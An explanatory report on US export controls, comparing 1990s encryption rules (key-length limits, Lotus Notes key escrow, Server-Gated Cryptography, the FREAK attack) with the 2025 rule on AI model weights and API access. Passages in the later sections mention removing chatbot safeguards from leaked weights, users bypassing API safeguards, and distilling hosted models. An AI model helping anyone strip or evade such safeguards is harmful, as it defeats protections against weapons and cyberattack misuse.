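# Export controls on encryption products and on AI model weights when the model can be used remotely

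## What is controlled when encryption software or an AI model is exported?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, usually a license, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. The United States has long controlled exports of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced electronics. It has also tried to control two things that cost almost nothing to copy: encryption software, mainly in the 1990s, and, in a rule of January 2025, the weights of artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Both times officials wanted to keep a capability out of certain foreign hands, and the rules they wrote controlled items that a person can ship, mail or upload.

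That approach suits a program that runs on the user's own computer. It suits AI less well, because a company can keep its model on its own servers and sell access to it. A customer in another country can then get much of the model's use without ever receiving the weights that the rules cover.

### How a license requirement attaches

Most exports of civilian goods, software and technology from the United States fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under BIS's *Part 730*, the opening chapter of the regulations, the EAR cover nearly anything that no other agency controls exclusively. This includes purely civilian goods as well as "dual-use" items, the common term for items with both civilian uses and uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass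 destruction. The State Department controls weapons through the US Munitions List, which it keeps under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license, and BIS notes that only a relatively small percentage of exports require a license application. BIS's *Part 732* lists five facts that determine whether a transaction needs a license: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what other activities they are involved in.

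Exporters ordinarily use a list and a chart to determine whether they need a license. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the reasons for controlling it. For instance, gravity meters have the code 6A007, and BIS controls them for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination and those reasons on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. An X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a license, unless an exception in the EAR applies. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list get a catch-all code, EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

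Some license requirements don't depend on the list. BIS can require a license because of the end use (a missile program, say) or the end user, so even an ordinary laptop may need one. Virtually all exports to embargoed countries such as Cuba also need a license. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company, without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter that lists the transactions that now need a license. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order that the AI company Anthropic received in June 2026 as an is-informed letter.

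A license requirement means that the exporter must apply to BIS for permission. BIS usually announces in advance whether it will review applications case by case, with a presumption of approval, or with a presumption of denial, which for most exporters is close to a ban.

One rule can use several of these hooks together. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that November, starts from listed items, namely advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It adds a requirement by destination for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. It also adds a requirement by end use. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country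 under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. (The text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.)

American goods stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, so BIS can write rules for a data center in Malaysia, and a German company that sends an American chip on to China may need a license from BIS. Foreign-made goods are generally also subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent for the most restricted destinations. For a few sensitive products, any amount is enough. Goods that a foreign factory makes directly from specified American technology can also be covered.

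### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which covers e-mailing a file abroad. The definition also covers a release, in which someone reveals controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person. A release inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question is disputed.

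BIS's *Part 734* generally excludes published information, published software and the results of fundamental research from the EAR. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM is covered.

In 1994, the engineer Phil Karn asked for permission to export a diskette with the source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The book had already sold around 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas. The State Department classed the diskette as a defense article anyway, and Karn lost in court in March 1996, when the judge treated its export as a political question. The control therefore applied to a copy that a computer could use straight away, rather than to the knowledge itself, since any foreign reader with the book could type in the code.

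### Encryption and language models

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a secret number. In the simplest systems, the same key reverses the scrambling. The procedure is often public, so an eavesdropper who finds no flaw in it has to try one key after another, and the safety of the message depends on how many keys there are. A key of *n* bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1) has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine needs more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key, far longer than the age of the universe. Governments could therefore limit the strength of exported encryption by limiting key length, and American companies sold deliberately weakened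 "export-grade" versions abroad, usually with a short key.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is the model weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts, using a vast amount of text, until the model predicts well what comes next. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. The computer breaks the user's text (the prompt) into small pieces, uses the weights to calculate which piece is likely to follow, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. According to the Harvard Law Review, the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, make up the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run a copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, though training them may have taken thousands of chips running for months.

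Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and let customers use these closed-weight models through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the customer's prompt goes to the provider's servers, where inference happens, and only the answer comes back. The customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. A weight control, which requires a license to transfer model weights, does not obviously cover that exchange, since the weights stay on the provider's servers.

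### Three ways to get a capability from abroad

Someone outside the United States can use encryption software or an AI model in three ways. They can receive a copy and run it on their own computers, use a copy that someone else runs as a hosted service, or rent chips in another company's data center and run a copy there. The last option is rented computing, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Remote access means using a controlled item over a network without receiving it, and it covers both API access and rented computing.

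In 1995, export controls on encryption mattered in practice almost only for copies of the software. The best-known case is Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann. Jarvis and Martin describe how it spread quickly around the world, although sending it abroad without a license was a federal crime and Zimmermann said he would share the code only with fellow Americans. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason.

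Hosted encryption was technically possible, since people had been logging in to distant computers for decades. It defeats the purpose for most users, because their messages are readable on the way to the service and by whoever runs it. Renting a machine exposed messages in the same way and saved nothing, because an ordinary desktop computer ran the software well enough.

All three are in everyday use with AI in 2026. A foreign user can download an open-weight model as easily as an American can. The January 2025 rule did not control such models because published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, as noted in *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

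People inside and outside the United States ordinarily use closed-weight models as hosted services. The June 2026 order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have done this with its models.

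Rented computing matters for AI because the largest models need far more computing power than most users own. The renter still needs a model to run, either an open-weight model or their own, but can also use the chips to train a new one and take the weights home. In BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, one of the "red flags" for exporters is a request for rented computing to help train a model that the weight control would cover, for a company headquartered outside a group of favored countries.

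The November 2026 rule targets the chips themselves. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. BIS sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The scores of separate chips are added together. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP for a data center or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide. A chip with a score of 4,800 already counts as advanced under the control list, and 2,500 of those would reach the limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 would reach it, far more than the few chips a hobbyist or small firm might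 rent.

### The main dates

BIS did not formally remove the weight control until the November 2026 rule. It had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the January rule, which it never enforced, and some accounts, including the *Harvard Law Review* essay, treat the rule as gone from then on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Until November 1996 | The State Department controls encryption as an item on the US Munitions List. |
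| November 15, 1996 | President Clinton transfers non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. |
| January 14, 2000 | Commerce lets companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the first US export control on AI model weights. |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
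| November 19, 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and removes the weight control. |

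## Why did foreign users of 1990s encryption need their own copy?

Encryption protects a message only between the machine that scrambles it and the machine that unscrambles it. Everywhere else, the message is readable plaintext. If a firm in Paris had sent its letters to a server in California for encryption in 1996, they would have been exposed on the way there and to the American company running the server. To protect the letters on that trip, the firm would have needed strong encryption software in Paris, which is what the export rules withheld.

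Saltzer, Reed and Clark made the general case for encrypting at the two ends of a connection instead of inside the network in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). If the network does the encrypting, it has to manage the keys, so users must trust it. The data are also readable inside the destination computer before they reach the right program, and that program still has to check that the message is genuine. The paper did see a separate use for network encryption, as a safeguard against a user or program deliberately sending out information it shouldn't, rather than as a way to keep users' own messages private.

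Both people exchanging an encrypted message need suitable software, because a program that handles only short keys can't read a message encrypted with a long one. So a foreigner who couldn't get the product had to find another copy or another supplier to use encryption of that strength. Asked whether a company could use 128-bit encryption with its branches abroad, John Hemming, the head of a British firm called MarketNet, replied in *crypto export laws* (1996) that the restriction lay in having software that would run at 128 bits. There were other suppliers, and Hemming wrote that his firm was working on a 128-bit browser that people outside the United States could get.

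### What companies could send abroad

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set the terms when control of civilian encryption passed to the Commerce Department. Under this rule from the bureau (later BIS), which took effect on December 30, 1996, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days. For two years they could also export 56-bit products if they committed to building or selling "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Companies had to renew the 56-bit permission every six months by showing progress on their plans.

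Officials treated key recovery products favorably. Exporters needed a license to send most other encryption, including an ordinary 128-bit browser, to any country except Canada, and officials decided case by case.

The rule was stricter than the EAR's treatment of most other software. Encryption software stayed under control even after publication, and a foreign product containing any controlled American encryption was subject to the EAR. Exporters also couldn't argue that foreigners already had equally good products, because President Clinton had determined that American exports might do harm even where comparable foreign products were available. A browser like Hemming's therefore didn't help an American company get a license.

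The bureau said it controlled encryption programs for their "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not for any ideas the code might convey. That April, a federal judge had ruled that source code is speech, so this mattered in court. The distinction also explains why the bureau exempted printed source code but controlled the same code on a disk.

The internet made it hard to say when a copy had left the country, and the bureau dealt with this by writing a special definition of export for encryption software. Under it, a person exported the software by making it available for transfer on a website, bulletin board or file server that people abroad could reach. It didn't matter whether the person had sent it to anyone. The exception was for people who took adequate precautions, and the rule spelled out what a download site had to do:

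- check the address of every computer that asked for the software, and verify that it was in the United States;
- notify the person downloading that the software was under export control and that they couldn't export it without a license;
- get the person to acknowledge this.

A site could use other precautions if the bureau approved them in writing. These rules concerned people who wanted to get their own copy of the software. The definition did not address foreigners who used a copy that stayed on an American server, and for the reasons above, few would have wanted to use the software that way.

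### How weak the exported products were

For most people, the main encryption product was the web browser. A browser and a website used a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to agree on a secret key and then encrypt their traffic with it. Netscape, then a leading browser maker, had a domestic edition with 128-bit keys and an export edition with 40-bit keys.

The export browser differed only slightly from the domestic one. McKay (1997), in *Fortify for Netscape*, explained that the encryption functions in the export browser had no built-in limit on key length. The browser generated a 40-bit secret and, where a cipher needed a longer key, padded it with material that it sent unencrypted. With a 128-bit key, an eavesdropper could read 88 of the bits and had to guess only the other 40.

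On January 28, 1997, Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, showed how little work it took to break 40-bit encryption. Using about 250 idle university machines, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour, Goldberg solved a 40-bit challenge from the company RSA Data Security and announced the solution just under three and a half hours after the contest began (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*).

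At that rate it takes 11 hours to try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. On average the right key turns up halfway through, after five and a half hours, but Goldberg found it after trying about a third of them. For a 128-bit key the same machines would need 2^88 times as long.

| Key length | Terms for export under the December 1996 rule | Time to try every key at 100 billion an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | One-time review for mass-market software | 11 hours |
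| 56 bits | Allowed for two years in return for key recovery plans | 82 years |
| 64 bits | Case-by-case license, unless the product had key recovery | 21,000 years |
| 128 bits | Case-by-case license, unless the product had key recovery | about 4 × 10^23 years |

The keys in the middle rows were less safe than they look, because computers kept getting faster. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the public records. In the summer of 1995, the first people to break a 40-bit SSL session took eight days, and a few weeks later a group of about 200 volunteers broke another in 31.8 hours. By July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine that tested about 89 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The same machine would need around 10^20 years for a 128-bit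 key.

These were the public efforts of students, volunteers and a charity. An intelligence agency, a well-funded criminal or a rival company could presumably do better. The 40-bit limit that kept foreign messages readable to the US government also left them readable to anyone else with enough computing power.

### Lotus Notes

The software company Lotus tried to get around that problem. Its Notes program, which businesses used for e-mail and shared documents, came in a North American Edition and an International Edition. *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996) describes a new scheme for the International Edition that Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, announced at a security conference in January 1996. Foreign customers would get 64-bit keys, and the US government would get 24 of those bits.

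Charlie Kaufman, who worked with Ozzie, posted the company's technical explanation in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996). The scheme used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt data with the public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The US government gave Lotus a public key and kept the private one. Each time the International Edition encrypted something confidential, it picked a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of those bits with the government's public key, and attached the result to the encrypted data.

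An ordinary eavesdropper then had to search all 64 bits, which would take 21,000 years at Goldberg's rate. The government could unlock its 24 bits and search only the remaining 40, which would take 11 hours on the same machines and much less on better ones.

A user might have tried to strip out the field attached for the government. To prevent this, the recipient's copy of Notes calculated what the field should contain and would not decrypt the message if it was missing or wrong. Anyone trying to get around this check would therefore have had to alter the software at both ends. Kaufman conceded that software can't rule out tampering.

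Every copy of the International Edition relied on the same government key. Edwards (1996), in *Lotus key breaking?*, relayed a newsletter's criticism that this key was a single point of failure, and asked whether it was time to try cracking it. Anyone who worked out or stole the private key would have had the government's head start in breaking every international customer's encryption. Kaufman wrote that Lotus still opposed the regulations that made such a complex scheme necessary.

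### Server-Gated Cryptography

Banks had the most to lose from 40-bit encryption, and they were the customers the government was most willing to trust. In June 1997 the Commerce Department let the two main browser makers, Netscape and Microsoft, export browsers that used 128-bit encryption with approved banks and weaker encryption with almost everyone else. Microsoft called the technique Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called its version "step-up". This was the closest thing in the 1990s to controlling encryption through a service, since a foreign user's protection depended on which server the browser connected to.

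The technique relies on certificates. A certificate is a digital document in which a company known as a certificate authority vouches for a website's identity. Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, in *SSL step-up*, Netscape's patent, describe how an export browser decided whether it could use strong encryption:

1. The browser contacts the server and sends a list of the encryption methods it will accept, all of them weak.
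2. The server sends back its certificate, and the two sides set up a weakly encrypted session. This exchange is called a handshake.
3. The browser checks whether the certificate carries a special mark of approval. It also follows the chain of signatures on the certificate back to the authority at the top, and checks that authority against a list inside the browser.
4. If the server fails the check, the session continues with weak encryption.
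5. If the server passes, the browser starts a second handshake before it sends any of the user's data. This time its list includes strong methods, and the two sides switch to one of them.

The browser needed two handshakes because SSL made it send its list of ciphers before it received the server's certificate. Netscape could have avoided this by changing the protocol, but too many servers already used it. Users couldn't edit the browser's list of certificate authorities, since it could contain only those the government had approved.

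The Commerce Department therefore licensed the browser makers and approved the certificate authorities, which decided which websites qualified under the government's terms. VeriSign, a leading certificate authority, got its license in July 1997 after the National Security Agency and the FBI reviewed its plan, according to a news agency report that Farber (1997) reposted in *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*. American companies could use the special certificates on servers in the United States, and financial institutions could use them on servers anywhere. *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* adds that the certificate authorities had to agree by contract to issue the certificates only to authorized users.

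Microsoft (1997) said the government trusted banks because the law required them to keep records of their transactions and they had a history of handing over information in response to proper law enforcement requests. So the government could get information from a bank without breaking the encryption between the bank and its customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) reflects the same reasoning. This rule let companies export encryption of any key length to banks in listed countries, for the banks' own business and for communication with their customers. It excluded communication between customers, where there might be no bank holding a readable copy.

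The scheme started slowly. In a July 1997 post, *Re: Verisign gets export approval*, Tom Weinstein, one of the Netscape engineers behind the patent, called VeriSign's license meaningless until organizations started getting approved. The scheme then spread well beyond banking. InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reports that VeriSign won permission to sell the certificates to online merchants, health care and insurance organizations, and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A further rule covered online merchants in all but seven countries, and InternetNews' *VeriSign Offers 128-bit Encryption To Hong Kong Web Broker* describes one foreign company that benefited.

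Lucky Green, posting in the same mailing list thread as Weinstein, objected (1997) that the arrangement gave the government and VeriSign a "master-off switch" in every customer's business. If the government stopped approving of a bank, VeriSign could revoke its certificate and the bank's foreign customers would lose strong encryption. Green was predicting this and gave no case where it had happened, but seems right that the arrangement gave them that power. Certificates also expire, so refusing to renew one would have had the same effect before long.

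That power depended on users not modifying their browsers. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains that the export browsers already contained the strong encryption code, switched off by default. Netscape had advertised this as a convenience. Its announcement, reposted by Glenn (1997) in *Netscape, 128-bit export*, told foreign users of its latest browser that they wouldn't need to download a new version. McKay's free add-on, Fortify, changed the browser in a few places so that it used 128-bit keys with any server that supported them, without needing a special certificate. This was possible because the encryption code was already on the user's computer, and approved servers had only supplied permission to use it.

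### What the control achieved, and the copies it could not recall

Lotus disliked the export controls, but in the January 1996 document Kaufman called them a success by one very important measure: no encryption product had spread to a mass market worldwide, and most communications still traveled as plaintext. Low demand may explain part of this, since most people weren't asking for encrypted e-mail. But the controls also weakened the encryption people got by default. Someone in Brazil or Japan who installed a standard American browser got 40-bit encryption and had to make an effort to get anything better. A weak default was useful to a government that wanted to read a lot of foreign traffic cheaply, even if some determined users escaped it.

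The length of the delay depended on the user. A foreign bank customer could have strong encryption from 1997 or soon after if the bank had a certificate. Anyone willing to install Fortify could have it in 1997 on every website that offered it. Everyone else mostly had to wait until January 2000, when the Commerce Department gave in to pressure, largely from American companies, and dropped its limits on key length for most customers. Microsoft and other vendors stopped shipping weak versions shortly afterwards, according to *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*.

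The export control had no effect on copies of PGP that were already abroad. The software had no certificate to revoke and didn't need a company's server. Each copy was complete, and its owner could make more at no cost. The government investigated Philip Zimmermann, PGP's creator, for three years, but convicting him would not have disabled any copies.

The case might still have discouraged other programmers. Jarvis and Martin suggest that a court ruling that putting software online amounts to exporting it could also have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States, where the government had no law against distributing it. Prosecutors dropped the case without testing the argument, but the bureau adopted much the same idea in its December 1996 rule. By then PGP had been circulating for years, and the rule could only affect programs that people hadn't yet posted.

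### Why Americans ended up with weak encryption too

The rules didn't limit the encryption Americans could use at home, but in practice they weakened it, partly because of what companies chose to sell. Jarvis and Martin note that manufacturers who were supposed to make a strong product for the domestic market and a weaker one for export often made only the weaker one, which was legal in both. Where a strong edition existed, customers had to seek it out. In 1999, Netscape's customers still had to download a whole new browser to go from 56-bit to 128-bit encryption, until the company released a small patch, Computerworld reported in *Netscape offers added security browser*.

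Export controls also weakened Americans' communication with foreigners, because two programs can only use an encryption method that both support. The two editions of Lotus Notes used the largest key size that both could handle. Under the new scheme, the government had access to 24 bits of the key unless the data stayed entirely within the North American Edition. An American company's Notes messages to its Frankfurt office therefore had the weaker encryption of the edition used in Frankfurt, whichever edition the company had bought at home.

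Websites that wanted foreign customers also had to accept export-grade encryption. Many still accepted it long after the rules changed, because disabling it might lock out people with old browsers. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could exploit this against people with modern software. In the FREAK attack, someone on the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, a public key short enough to export in the 1990s. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept this key even though they hadn't requested it. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking such a key at about $100. Websites tended to reuse the key, so an attacker could often use the result for many sessions.

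Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of the secure web servers that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA keys on March 3, 2015, the day the FREAK attack became public. The affected sites included those of the White House, the Internal Revenue Service and the National Security Agency, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Attack of the week* (2015), though FREAK worked only on visitors with a vulnerable browser. Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, could affect 8.5 percent of the million most popular websites, according to Adrian.

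Most of the affected servers stopped accepting the old keys within a week. A year later, 1.8 percent of trusted servers still accepted them, more than 16 years after the export rule that made them necessary.

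## What did the rules on model weights cover, and why did they leave API access open?

Unlike the browser makers of the 1990s, an AI company can serve foreign customers without sending them a copy of its product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, relied on this difference. It required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country but added no restrictions on using those models through an API.

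The rule also limited exports of advanced chips, because someone with enough chips could train a comparable model instead of obtaining an American one. The default cap for most countries was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) in total through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though approved companies could import more.

### Which models the rule covered

BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new code, 4E091. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task), but not collecting and selecting the data.

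BIS explained the count using a simple model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* pieces of data. Running one piece of data through the model takes 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes another 4*N*. Training on all *D* pieces therefore takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

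By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them on every piece of text reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision used for the earlier TPP score. At an average of 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations.

BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability, because the two are correlated and developers set the amount in advance. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because controls on smaller models would have been ineffective, since companies already stored those models all over the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

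BIS wrote a rule for small models trained on a larger model's output, which a simple count of training operations would miss. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single closed-weight model, the developer had to add to the count the operations spent on generating that data and on training the closed model. A small model distilled from a covered model would therefore usually have been covered too. The rule required a license for the distilled model's weights, but not for the questions and answers used to train it.

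Open-weight models were outside the control because their weights are published. If a developer trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, the result also stayed outside the control as long as the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

A company could have posted its weights on a public website without a license, but would have needed one to send the same file privately to a firm in Brazil. BIS justified this exemption by saying that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for now, citing small AI safety research groups and small companies that build translation software. The 1996 encryption rule, by contrast, kept encryption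 software under control even after it was published.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. A closed model qualified if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that matched the best open one on widely used benchmarks. If that number was 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations needed no license. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker model when they could download a stronger one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

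### Where the weights could go

The license requirement applied to every destination, including close allies, and to transfers inside a foreign country. BIS then created an exception, so that many companies would not have to apply. To use it for weights, an exporter had to meet these conditions:

- the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed places, which included Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not Poland, Israel or Singapore;
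- the recipient was not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- the facility that would store the weights met BIS's security standards, which companies had until January 15, 2026 to put in place.

The exception depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where it stored the weights. An American company could have used it to store weights in its own secure data center in Brazil, while a Brazilian company with a data center in Germany would have needed a license. BIS planned to review applications for such companies with a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the listed places didn't need a license to let their permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights.

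BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad. It treated the data center as a factory, the chips as major components of it, and the weights as its product, so the weights were subject to the EAR if the chips were. BIS considered it impossible to train a model of this size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. A French company that trained a covered model in France on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian firm, even if no American had handled them. Further training on other chips did not remove the weights from US control.

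The security standards required a data center to match the requirements of FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that hold sensitive data. An outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have unescorted access.

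The conditions also required the operator to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined API, such as one for inference or fine-tuning, and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

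Transferring a one-terabyte set of weights over six months would take a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 words of English text every second. A popular chatbot sends more than that to all its users combined, so it would have had to connect to the outside world through a narrow API. Under these standards, the API was a security measure as well as a way to sell the model.

### Why BIS left the API open

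BIS worried that a single leak of weights could do lasting harm. If a terrorist organization got the weights of an advanced model, it might have the model's full abilities permanently. Developers build safeguards into chatbots and APIs to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. The group could also copy the file and send it anywhere instantly. BIS noted that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and it considered the risk of diversion even greater with weights.

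BIS expected the control to work because weights are hard to replace. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or can be reconstructed, but the model produces nothing useful without its trained weights. A group without thousands of advanced chips could not train its own weights.

An API provider, by contrast, can improve the safeguards or close a customer's account. BIS didn't set out this comparison point by point. It said it left APIs alone so that people around the world could keep benefiting from even the most advanced models through "structured mechanisms", meaning apps and APIs. Meanwhile, keeping the weights in secure places would give developers and officials time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before its weights spread. BIS also had to consider American technological leadership, which the 2018 export control law treats as a national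 security interest. Shutting out foreign API customers would presumably have cost American developers a lot of business.

This reasoning is weakest where it relies on safeguards. BIS wrote that they "help to prevent" a model from completing dangerous tasks, but did not estimate how often they fail. A foreign user who bypassed them could have received dangerous help from a covered model without triggering the license requirement.

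BIS addressed API access again in its conditions for approved data centers, which could receive large numbers of advanced chips without a license for each shipment. Their owners could not train a covered model outside the listed places, or rent out chips to train one for a company headquartered elsewhere. But the conditions stated that API access and rented computing for inference "are not prohibited". They treated training differently because only training produces new weights.

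Under the same sentence, API access and rented inference would "only become prohibited if equivalent restrictions are put in place" for computing based in the United States. If BIS had later decided that companies in some country should not use the most advanced models at all, it could not have barred approved data centers in Brazil from serving those companies without also barring data centers in Virginia.

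BIS did not explain the proviso. It was probably meant to reassure companies that were deciding where to build, since a ban that applied only abroad would have sent their customers to American data centers without keeping the model from anyone. BIS could have amended the proviso later to restrict API access, just as it could amend any other part of its regulations.

Approved data centers were also limited in whom they could serve. Another condition made them responsible for ensuring that nobody used controlled items, including the data centers' chips, to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or for censorship or unlawful surveillance, so they could hardly have relied on the API clause to answer questions for the Chinese army.

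### An example

Suppose an American developer had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model came close to matching it. The developer wanted to do business in Germany, which was on the list of favored places, in Brazil, which was not, and in China, which is under a US arms embargo. The table shows what the rule would have required once companies had to comply with all of it.

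| What the developer does | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights in its own secure data center there | No application, under the exception | No application, under the exception | License needed |
| Sends the weights to a local company with a secure data center | No application, under the exception | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
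| Sells API access from servers in the United States | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |

A business in Shanghai could therefore have used the same model as one in Munich. The developer could have stored the weights in Germany to give the Munich customer faster service, but it would have had to serve the Shanghai customer from more distant servers outside China. BIS recognized that developers might need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

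The bottom row describes only this rule. Other restrictions, such as sanctions, could still have ruled out particular customers, and the developer could have refused Chinese business under its own terms. The row fits BIS's older view that a foreigner who uses hosted software without receiving any code has not received an export. The law firm Wiley recounts that view in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

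### How the rule ended

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The industry and several American allies had protested the rule, Morrison Foerster notes.

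4E091 stayed in the EAR because a press release doesn't change the text of a regulation, and companies had to decide how risky it was to ignore it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier said it intended to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework.

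The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, which had been in the regulations for 22 months. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule as surviving, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US rules over foreign-made advanced chips. The API condition and its proviso are not on that list, so they appear to have been removed too.

The weights of an American closed model have no entry of their own, so they presumably fall into the EAR99 catch-all category. An American developer can probably give its weights to an ordinary Brazilian cloud company without asking BIS for permission, unless BIS sends it an is-informed letter.

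### What keeps closed weights at home now

Developers have commercial reasons not to share their weights. A customer with a copy could run the model without paying the developer for each use, and might give the copy to a competitor. BIS observed in January 2025, before any control applied, that developers already closely guarded the weights of the most advanced closed models.

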